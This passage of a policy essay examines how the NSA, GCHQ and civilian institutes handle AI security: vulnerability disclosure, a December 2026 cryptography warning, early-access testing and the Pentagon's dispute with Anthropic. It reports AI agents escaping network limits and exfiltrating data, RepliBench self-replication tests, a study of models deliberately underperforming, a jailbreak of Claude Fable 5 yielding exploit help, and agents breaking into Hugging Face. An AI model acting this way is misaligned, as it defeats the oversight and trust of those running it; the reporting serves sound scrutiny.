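Later that month the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, while using it to find software weaknesses. The account in New York Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* comes from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, so it deserves some caution. It links the loss to export restrictions the Trump administration had placed on Anthropic. The report does not say whether the NSA meant to fix the weaknesses or exploit them, and finding them is the first step in either.

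If the *Financial Times* is right, Anthropic was using the same family of models to help both defenders, through Glasswing, and the NSA's attackers. This need not be dishonest, since the NSA also does both kinds of work. But it weakens the "nobody but us" case for keeping flaws secret, because a Glasswing partner could use Mythos to find the same flaws as the NSA, and so could anyone who stole the model or built one as capable. The agency might also start to prefer that Anthropic search some products less thoroughly for the public. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a company with engineers inside the NSA would find it hard to prove that it hasn't.

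### What officials said in December

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that "frontier SI companies" had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." SI stands for super intelligence, the government's term for advanced AI. According to the extracts in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA described the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, as a "significant threat". It told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

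In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several methods that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but did not say anyone had broken or weakened them. None of those methods had been approved for national security systems.

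The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms now in use, and was separate from Anthropic's published work on lattices. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". The NCSC had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA", as Martin reported.

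More specific claims come only from the press or outside experts. An unnamed US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but declined to say which companies had made it (reprinted by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The *Financial Times* attributed the warning to breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic and said the breakthroughs had not compromised RSA-2048, the common 2,048-bit form of RSA. The *New York Times*, relying on anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and limit it to a small team working closely with the agency. The last two accounts appear in Techkoll's *NSA bad Open AI och Anthropic pausa kryptografiforskning, enligt New York Times* (2026), a summary the Swedish news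 site produced with AI.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that the government or its partners had briefed his company on "something". He said he could not give all the details yet, but told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His advice about what to replace went further than any official statement.

### What the discovery might be

Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, made a more precise guess. Tsai quotes him as saying that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might remain usable for a while. The 256-bit curves include P-256, which Dual_EC used, and Curve25519, which protects most web connections. Valsorda reasoned that a new quantum attack would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum computers,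 and the NSA had mentioned no such advance. He concluded that the AI companies had probably found an attack that works on ordinary computers.

His reasoning is plausible, but the guidance is weak evidence for it. The NSA did suggest 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It also told operators to remove weaker elliptic curves and, according to iTnews, to use its older approved algorithms on servers that can't yet run TLS 1.3. But the NSA had already required larger keys for national security systems, so it could have given the same advice without any new attack on the smaller ones.

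An attack of the kind he suspects would show how the two American statements could both be true. The best published attacks on a 256-bit curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new method cut the exponent by a third:

| Curve | Steps for the best published attack | Steps if the exponent fell by a third |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁵ |
| 384-bit | 2¹⁹² | 2¹²⁸ |

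An attack of 2⁸⁵ steps would still take over 500 million times as many steps as trying every key of the old Data Encryption Standard. A rich state might manage that for a few valuable targets, but no criminal could. Breaking the larger curve would remain infeasible. The threat to military secrets would be significant, but for everyone else it would not be immediate or widespread.

A weaker Curve25519 would also change the argument over hybrid encryption. In today's usual hybrid, ML-KEM would have to provide most of the protection, and users would lose much of the safety margin that Bernstein wanted to keep. Hybrid users would still be far better off than people who rely on Curve25519 alone.

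### What the prompt warning shows

The NSA acted better here than it did with EternalBlue, which it used for more than five years before telling Microsoft. This time it warned the public without waiting for a leak or an attack. It also recommended stronger encryption, which will make it harder for the agency to intercept messages. The NCSC's chief executive backed the warning in a statement the same day. So did Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, in a joint statement covered by PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

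But it was an easier test than EternalBlue. The NSA could not have expected to keep such a discovery to itself for long, because more than one AI company had made disclosures, Cloudflare had received a briefing, and rivals abroad might be using similar models. American national security systems also depend on cryptography, and that kind of dependence earlier looked like the condition most likely to make an agency choose defence. We can also tell little from the word "recent" about how long the NSA had known before it spoke.

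Philip Reiner, who heads the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, thought that the companies had disclosed responsibly and the government had "moved fast". He added that data adversaries had already stolen was "now on an even tighter clock", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A warning cannot protect that data, because no patch can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary already holds.

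### What the secrecy protects

Secrecy is easier to defend here than for an ordinary software flaw. Microsoft could fix the Windows file-sharing flaw with one patch, but no patch can fix an elliptic curve, so every organisation that uses one has to find where it is used and replace it. Britain's timetable gives even the most important systems until the end of 2030. In the United States, a June executive order set deadlines of 2030 for key exchange in the government's most valuable systems and 2031 for their signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. If the method became public now, attackers could start using and improving it years before everyone had switched.

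The same secrecy also protects whatever advantage the agencies have. Until users migrate, an agency that knows the method and can afford to run it could do several things:

- **Read old messages.** It could decrypt traffic already in its archives, if the traffic used only the weak method.
- **Collect more.** It could record the connections of targets that are slow to upgrade, and decrypt them later or at once.
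- **Forge signatures.** If the attack recovers private signing keys, it could impersonate a website or make malware look like a genuine update.

Nobody has produced evidence that the NSA or GCHQ is doing any of this with the new discovery, and the attack may be too expensive even for them. But the interests of the two missions overlap unusually well, because the defenders want the method kept secret until people have moved, and the attackers would want the same.

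The reported request to pause research fits both motives too. A pause would mean fewer people who could leak the method and fewer computers from which a foreign spy could steal it. CBS News noted that any code-breaking method an AI company discovers may be vulnerable to theft. But the pause would also leave the NSA close to the one team still allowed to continue, with an early view of everything that team found. The secrecy about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s served both missions in much the same way.

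The warning's vagueness also caused problems. It came two days after Anthropic published its theoretical attack on lattices, and some early coverage, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), connected the two. A reader could easily have concluded that the danger was in ML-KEM, which the NSA wanted people to adopt. Others had to guess what the danger was. Hours after the warning, four Bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to a newer type of address, CoinDesk reported.

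The government could probably reduce that confusion by naming the affected algorithms and key lengths while keeping the method secret. This would show attackers where to look, but Prince and Valsorda have already said publicly where they would look. Administrators with thousands of systems would gain more than attackers, because they could replace the weakest systems first. The NSA could also commit to a date for publishing the method, or at least for reviewing the decision to withhold it. Otherwise, secrecy meant to protect users who are slow to upgrade could let the agency read their messages indefinitely.

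### Does the VEP cover these flaws?

Whether a flaw must go to the board depends on how the government learned of it. If the NSA finds a software flaw itself with Mythos, the ordinary rule should still apply, and the agency should submit the flaw to the board. But the VEP charter lets an agency leave a flaw out of the review if an agreement forbids it to tell the maker, so the terms on which an AI company supplies its model or its engineers' help could keep a flaw from being reviewed.

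A flaw that arrives through Gold Eagle is already being reported to its maker, so the VEP board has little left to decide about whether the government should disclose it. But even if the board chose disclosure from the start, an offensive unit could still use the flaw in the weeks before the maker has a patch, as Daniel's 2014 questions allowed. With AI-written exploits, a few weeks could be long enough for a serious operation.

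The process is least suited to the December discovery. Under the charter, the last step is to contact the product's maker, but an algorithm used in thousands of products has no single maker to contact. The 2010 policy largely let the NSA decide whether flaws in cryptography it had certified reached the board. Even if the board considers the new discovery, it can't decide alone whether the method becomes public, because the companies that made the discovery could publish the method themselves, unless they have agreed not to.

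Britain's rules may exempt the flaw from review too. GCHQ's equities process excludes flaws shared by partners who have already put them through a similar review, and the NCSC learned of this one from the Americans. But that exclusion should apply only if the NSA put the flaw through the VEP. Otherwise, GCHQ's own board ought to consider it. Whitehouse's answer that the questions were "for NSA" suggests that, in practice, Britain was leaving the decision to Washington.

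## What role do security agencies have in AI safety?

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Security agencies share this work with civilian bodies and the companies that build the models, and each group's role varies by task.

One part of AI safety is testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into networks or helping someone make a toxin. Testers often measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. For example, if 10 of 100 novices completed a task with only a search engine and 25 of another 100 completed it with a model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Testers also check whether a model follows instructions and stays within its limits. An agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, might delete files it was told to leave alone. Neither kind of test can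 replace the other, because a model's capabilities don't determine whether it follows instructions.

The remaining goals involve acting on the results. Developers report incidents so others can avoid similar ones, standards bodies document how to test and secure models, and someone has to delay a release when the risks are too high.

| Goal | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | NIST's testing centre, with the NSA central to classified cyber tests | The AI Security Institute |
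| Checking that models follow instructions and limits | Mostly the companies | The companies and the AI Security Institute |
| Reporting incidents | Voluntary federal guidance, partly from the NSA, and some state law | No general duty specific to frontier models |
| Setting standards | NIST, and the NSA for national security systems | The NCSC for security; the AI Security Institute publishes testing methods |
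| Delaying a release | Normally the company | Normally the company |

Neither country requires a company to get a licence before it releases a frontier model. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

### NIST's testing centre

The main American body that tests AI is civilian. According to the EA Crux Project, a reference site on AI risk, the government set it up inside NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained when announcing the change that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

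On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name.

The centre's mandate had changed more than the names suggest. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include checking that models obey their users, but NIST didn't list this.

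The centre still does a lot of testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and a criminal might find a way around the refusal.

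CAISI is a civilian body that works with intelligence agencies but does not report to one. Security agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who work on AI's national security risks. The NSA was among its first members in 2024. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The centre still opens some of its work to outsiders. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, it asked the public to comment by 22 February on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

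### The NSA's own centre

In September 2023 the NSA announced its AI Security Center, which by October 2026 was called the Super Intelligence Security Center. It belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the agency that works with companies. The AI center's original job was to protect AI from attackers, for example by advising organisations on how to stop them from copying a model or tampering with its training data. This extended the NSA's defensive mission to a new kind of software.

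The centre has since moved closer to the question of whether models obey. On 20 October 2026 it joined CAISSI, CISA and others in publishing ten practices for handling "SI control incidents". NSA (2026) defines these as cases in which agents take significant actions that have real-world effects and fall outside what their user intended. An agent might get around network restrictions, copy sensitive data to another system, or find and exploit a flaw to gain access it was never given. The guidance is meant to help organisations plan for, recognise, contain and report such incidents.

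AI safety researchers would call the more serious of these cases a loss of control. So an intelligence agency is already helping to write safety advice about risks beyond hackers and foreign spies. But the guidance is voluntary, and although the NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to follow it, the agency cannot make an AI company do so.

### Thirty days of early access

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a larger role and created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. In the order, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to "covered frontier models", a category that depends on how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

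For a company that takes part, the arrangement works roughly like this:

1. The company approaches the government about a model it is developing.
2. Officials assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified set of tests, or benchmark.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, working with officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon, as eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* describes.
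4. If it is, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before the wider release.
5. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of essential services, who also get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until about 1 August, to develop the benchmark. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, NSA, CISA, NIST and White House officials as the participants. NIST helps develop the benchmark, but the head of an intelligence agency decides which models count.

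How voluntary this is depends on the step. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasised that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to run the benchmark regardless. These accounts are compatible, because a company can decline to hand over an unreleased model but presumably can't stop the NSA from testing it once it is on sale.

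Classifying the benchmark has a good technical justification. If the test problems were public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model would score well by remembering the answers. A detailed list of attacks that the government considers dangerous would also help attackers. But classification prevents independent researchers from checking whether the tests are too easy, or whether the NSA treats one company's model differently from another's. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with the public-facing work of NIST and its centre, and claims that their work "is now being censored". This is an overstatement if it refers to all their work, since the centre has continued to publish drafts for comment, but the objection does apply to the classified tests.

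The benchmark also covers only part of AI safety. A model could pass because it is bad at hacking and still deceive its users or ignore their instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks.

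### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating the whole government's work on AI as head of the new Super Intelligence Force. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three others: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four runs NIST or its parent, the Commerce Department.

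The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The force's leaders will also look at how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and whether the government could respond better under its existing powers. A developer's reporting duties now depend partly on where it operates. California, for instance, passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

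The force is a coordinating body and does not test models itself. Clayton's background is in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution, and he became intelligence director only in August. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." That risk is a reason to be wary of delay, but a country that leads can also have more freedom to slow down. The force has been instructed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, so its report may reflect more than the views of security officials.

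### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has kept its main AI testing body in a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The body grew out of a government taskforce in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said its work would not change. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI.

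GCHQ has had ties to the institute from the start. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, sat on the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. When the institute changed its name in 2025, the government said it would draw on the expertise of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Later that year Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. GCHQ and the institute also work together in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government bodies and universities that studies how AI affects national security.

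These ties are close, but GCHQ does not direct the institute, whose officials answer to a science minister. The NCSC is the British body most like the NSA's centre. It mainly advises people on protecting AI systems from attack, while the institute mainly studies the harm those systems might do.

After its name change, the institute continued to publish research on loss of control. The institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers and keep running there. The tests covered 20 families of tasks, such as renting a server, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and earning money. The best model succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 families. It still had trouble with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies, and the researchers concluded that no model they tested was yet a credible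 threat.

A model could undermine all such testing by deliberately doing badly to hide what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined whether this can be detected. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably distinguish them from ordinary weak models. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

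An adviser to a security agency would want to know both results, but the researchers needed no state secrets to get them, and other scientists can check their methods. The institute keeps some findings about particular models private, especially when details could help attackers. It depends on companies' cooperation for early access, and it is not a regulator, so it cannot block a release.

### Why governments want spies involved

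Testers sometimes need classified information to judge whether a model is dangerous. A model's answer about nuclear weapons may be wrong even if it looks alarming, and one that looks harmless may contain the one detail a bomb-maker lacks. An AI company can't legally look up the classified facts needed to check such answers. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, began helping Anthropic. Its experts tested Claude using knowledge they could not share, then gave the company an unclassified list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter for dangerous conversations.

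The NSA can offer similar help with hacking. Its staff know which break-in methods work against well-defended networks and which ones foreign spies are using, so they can judge whether a model has found a new method or repeated a known one. The agency also has secure buildings and computers, which matter because a model without its safeguards is a hacking tool that a foreign government would like to steal. A record of the model's successful attacks is almost as valuable.

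Politicians also want the government to have early access to powerful models so that they don't learn about them from the news. Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, told a hearing two days after Trump signed the order that the government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do. He wanted CISA to use early access to produce practical guidance and repairs for the companies that run essential services, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

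This is a convincing case for involving security agencies in tests for misuse, but a weaker one for involving them in other kinds of safety work. For example, finding out whether an AI agent lied about finishing a task requires skill with AI models, where an intelligence agency has no obvious advantage over a university or a civilian institute. None of these reasons requires an agency to be in charge, since it could lend its experts and buildings to a civilian body, as the NSA does through the TRAINS Taskforce.

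### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Checking that a model stays within its limits is simpler when everyone agrees who sets them. Anthropic's contracts with the military prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Amodei refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

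The Pentagon argues that a commander must know a tool will work. Officials told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. They feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. Michael gave a broader reason on CNBC on 20 November. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, work that many of the department's suppliers do. The limits he described go well beyond the two at the centre of the court case.

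Anthropic argued in court that the government was punishing it for opposing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had misused a law meant for security threats. According to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026), former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, support the company and say its position strengthens America's lead in AI.

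A military can reasonably refuse to buy a product that may not do what it needs, but it can do so by choosing another supplier. The label also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and officials normally reserve it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so the department could plan around them. The Pentagon replies that it cannot plan around them if contractors build Claude into the systems they sell to the department.

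The department's own conduct complicates its case. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks failed, and by June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos. In May, Michael had described Mythos as a separate matter because it could find and patch flaws. Officials can believe that a model is unreliable for one job and useful for another, but that belief supports a narrow exclusion better than a general warning about the supplier.

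Two courts have disagreed about the label because Hegseth relied on two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the difference:

| Legal basis | Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10 of the US Code, section 3252 | Yes | In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the designation unlawful |
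| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | No, according to the majority | On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one |

Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. The appeals judges did not dispute that the company had acted in good faith. They wrote that what matters under the 2018 law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC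 News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. A company could be entirely open about a safety limit and still lose its military business because of it, as well as sales to any contractor that uses its model for military work. In its 13 October petition for rehearing, Anthropic said the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

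On 18 November, the government asked the full appeals court to deny a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other federal departments can still use Claude.

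## Would AI safety goals held by security agencies meet the same pressure?

The argument that AI safety would meet the same pressure has four premises:

1. A security agency gains from an AI system's dangerous abilities.
2. The public bears most of the risk.
3. Secrecy hides the agency's choice from people who might object.
4. Nobody with equal knowledge and authority speaks for safety.

If all four premises are true, an agency will tend to accept more danger than the public would, even if everyone in it is honest. The premises were largely true of EternalBlue, which gave the NSA years of intelligence while hospitals ran the vulnerable software and couldn't object because they didn't know about the flaw. The tendency weakens if any premise fails. For example, an agency that is exposed to the danger itself has its own reason to be careful.

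### A model that is unusually good at hacking

Suppose NSA testers find that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into networks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was such a model. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, it stands out more for exploiting flaws by itself, potentially within minutes or hours, than for finding them. That could give many more governments and criminal groups access to high-end hacking.

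A result that alarms a safety tester is useful to a security agency's hackers, as the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests. Companies that give the government early access to a model under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), can set conditions, including on how officials use it. But the order does not forbid an agency from attacking with a model it has tested.

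Delaying a general release serves both the NSA's defensive and offensive missions, because it keeps the model from criminals and from the agency's rivals. The two missions conflict over who else gets early access. If the maker of a popular firewall receives the model, it may find and fix a flaw that the NSA is using. Tech Policy Press points out that the order lets an intelligence agency help choose these early users. There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept a company off the list to protect an operation.

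If security agencies' AI safety goals met the same pressure, outsiders would find it hard to notice. Tech Policy Press says the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part.

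Other officials can argue for safety, but from a weak position. The NSA's director must consult CISA and White House officials before deciding whether a model is covered, but those consulted have no vote, unlike the departments on the VEP board. They may also know less about the models than the NSA does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not. Civilian agencies did have some contact with the model, since Anthropic had briefed CISA and NIST's testing centre was reportedly trying it. But the centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story in Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

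### A way past a model's safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. An agency could treat a jailbreak much like a zero-day, because it works until the developer finds out, and others may discover it too. The agency might use it to get around limits that a company refuses to lift, or to manipulate a model that a foreign ministry relies on. It would have less need for a jailbreak in its own hacking if the company already gave it a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

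Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of how the US government responded to a jailbreak in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. After hearing of this, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

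This is evidence against the idea that governments always hoard what they learn, because the government acted at once, and the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 as a result. But nobody could have kept this jailbreak secret for long, since Amazon knew about it and, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, so did five other companies. The restrictions also came from the Commerce Department, which has no hacking mission. A jailbreak that only the NSA knew about would be a much harder test of whether the government would act on what it learned.

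Secrecy can keep outsiders from telling whether a government is being too cautious or not cautious enough. Anthropic said that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, but Fox Business reported that the jailbreak had given access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Each side had a reason to prefer its own version, and outsiders had little evidence to judge them by. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that even Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

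### A standard that would limit the agency's own systems

The NSA helped write the October 2026 guidance on "SI control incidents". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should give each agent only the access it needs, let it connect only to approved addresses, and prepare ways to shut it down. The guidance is especially for organisations that train and test advanced agents with reduced safeguards. If the NSA is adapting Mythos for hacking, as the *Financial Times* reported, the NSA is probably one of those organisations, and the guidance could slow its own work.

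The critics' argument is weakest here. The text is public, NIST and CISA are joint authors, and members of a NIST consortium commented on it. Dual_EC was also in a public standard, but its danger came from a secret number that readers could not work out, while anyone can look for loopholes in plain English. The agency also has its own reason to want strict controls, since an AI agent that strays from its target could expose a secret operation.

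The guidance could still benefit the offensive mission. It covers only actions that nobody told an agent to take, so an agent that breaks into a foreign network on orders has not caused an incident. That is reasonable in a document about losing control, but it means the guidance sets no limit on deliberate attacks. Under the guidance, organisations would also voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the NSA's centre as well as NIST's. If an agent escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, the report could give the NSA a new zero-day. Because the practices are voluntary, an agency that works in secret could ignore them without the public finding out.

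### What the critics argue

Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Congress in June that AI "decisively tilts the scales in favor of disclosure" (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). He reasons that as AI makes it more common for others to rediscover a vulnerability, keeping it secret will be worth less and fixing it promptly will be worth more. Besides EternalBlue, he cites EpMe, an NSA exploit that Chinese hackers took over and used for years.

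His argument is persuasive for software flaws that a model finds, but less so for discoveries about the model itself. If testers find that a model is unexpectedly good at hacking, announcing it could attract attackers without giving anyone something to patch.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a more basic objection with her colleague Sarah Myers West. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that nobody can call a system safe until society has decided how much risk it will accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

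Engineers can express that decision as a number. On one scale that Khlaaf and Myers West cite, a system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Society has not agreed on such a figure for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have therefore set their own standards, and have used a supposed race with China to justify lower ones. Corporate secrecy protects the developers from scrutiny, and military classification hides how agencies use the models. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said this leaves "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

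This objection would still apply if AI companies or a civilian institute took over the NSA's role, because a general test of hacking or reasoning does not show that a model is safe for a particular job. But the paper also treated the danger from autonomous AI as speculative, and later events have weakened that claim. Rai recounts in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that in 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

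Other critics object to securitisation, or treating an issue as a threat to national security, so that secrecy and urgency replace ordinary public debate. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes "safety", which covers harm in general, from "security", which usually implies an enemy. It describes the renaming of Britain's institute as part of a possible "dangerous narrowing of focus". *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that the American debate had concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected other risks to national security. An opinion article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, also objects that the 2026 order moves AI governance away from NIST's open way of working and towards the NSA and the White House.

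The worry that safety goals are narrowing applies more to NIST's stated priorities for its centre than to the work of Britain's institute, which still studies loss of control.

### What the defenders argue

Supporters of a larger role for security agencies begin with the threat from other countries. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical ability and said, "We need to stay ahead of them." He spoke days after prosecutors announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer they accused of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices, according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026).

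AI safety depends partly on preventing theft, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. In the hearing that Hendrix transcribed, Representative Ogles warned that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, strip out its protections and release it publicly. A standards institute lacks the staff and powers to catch foreign spies.

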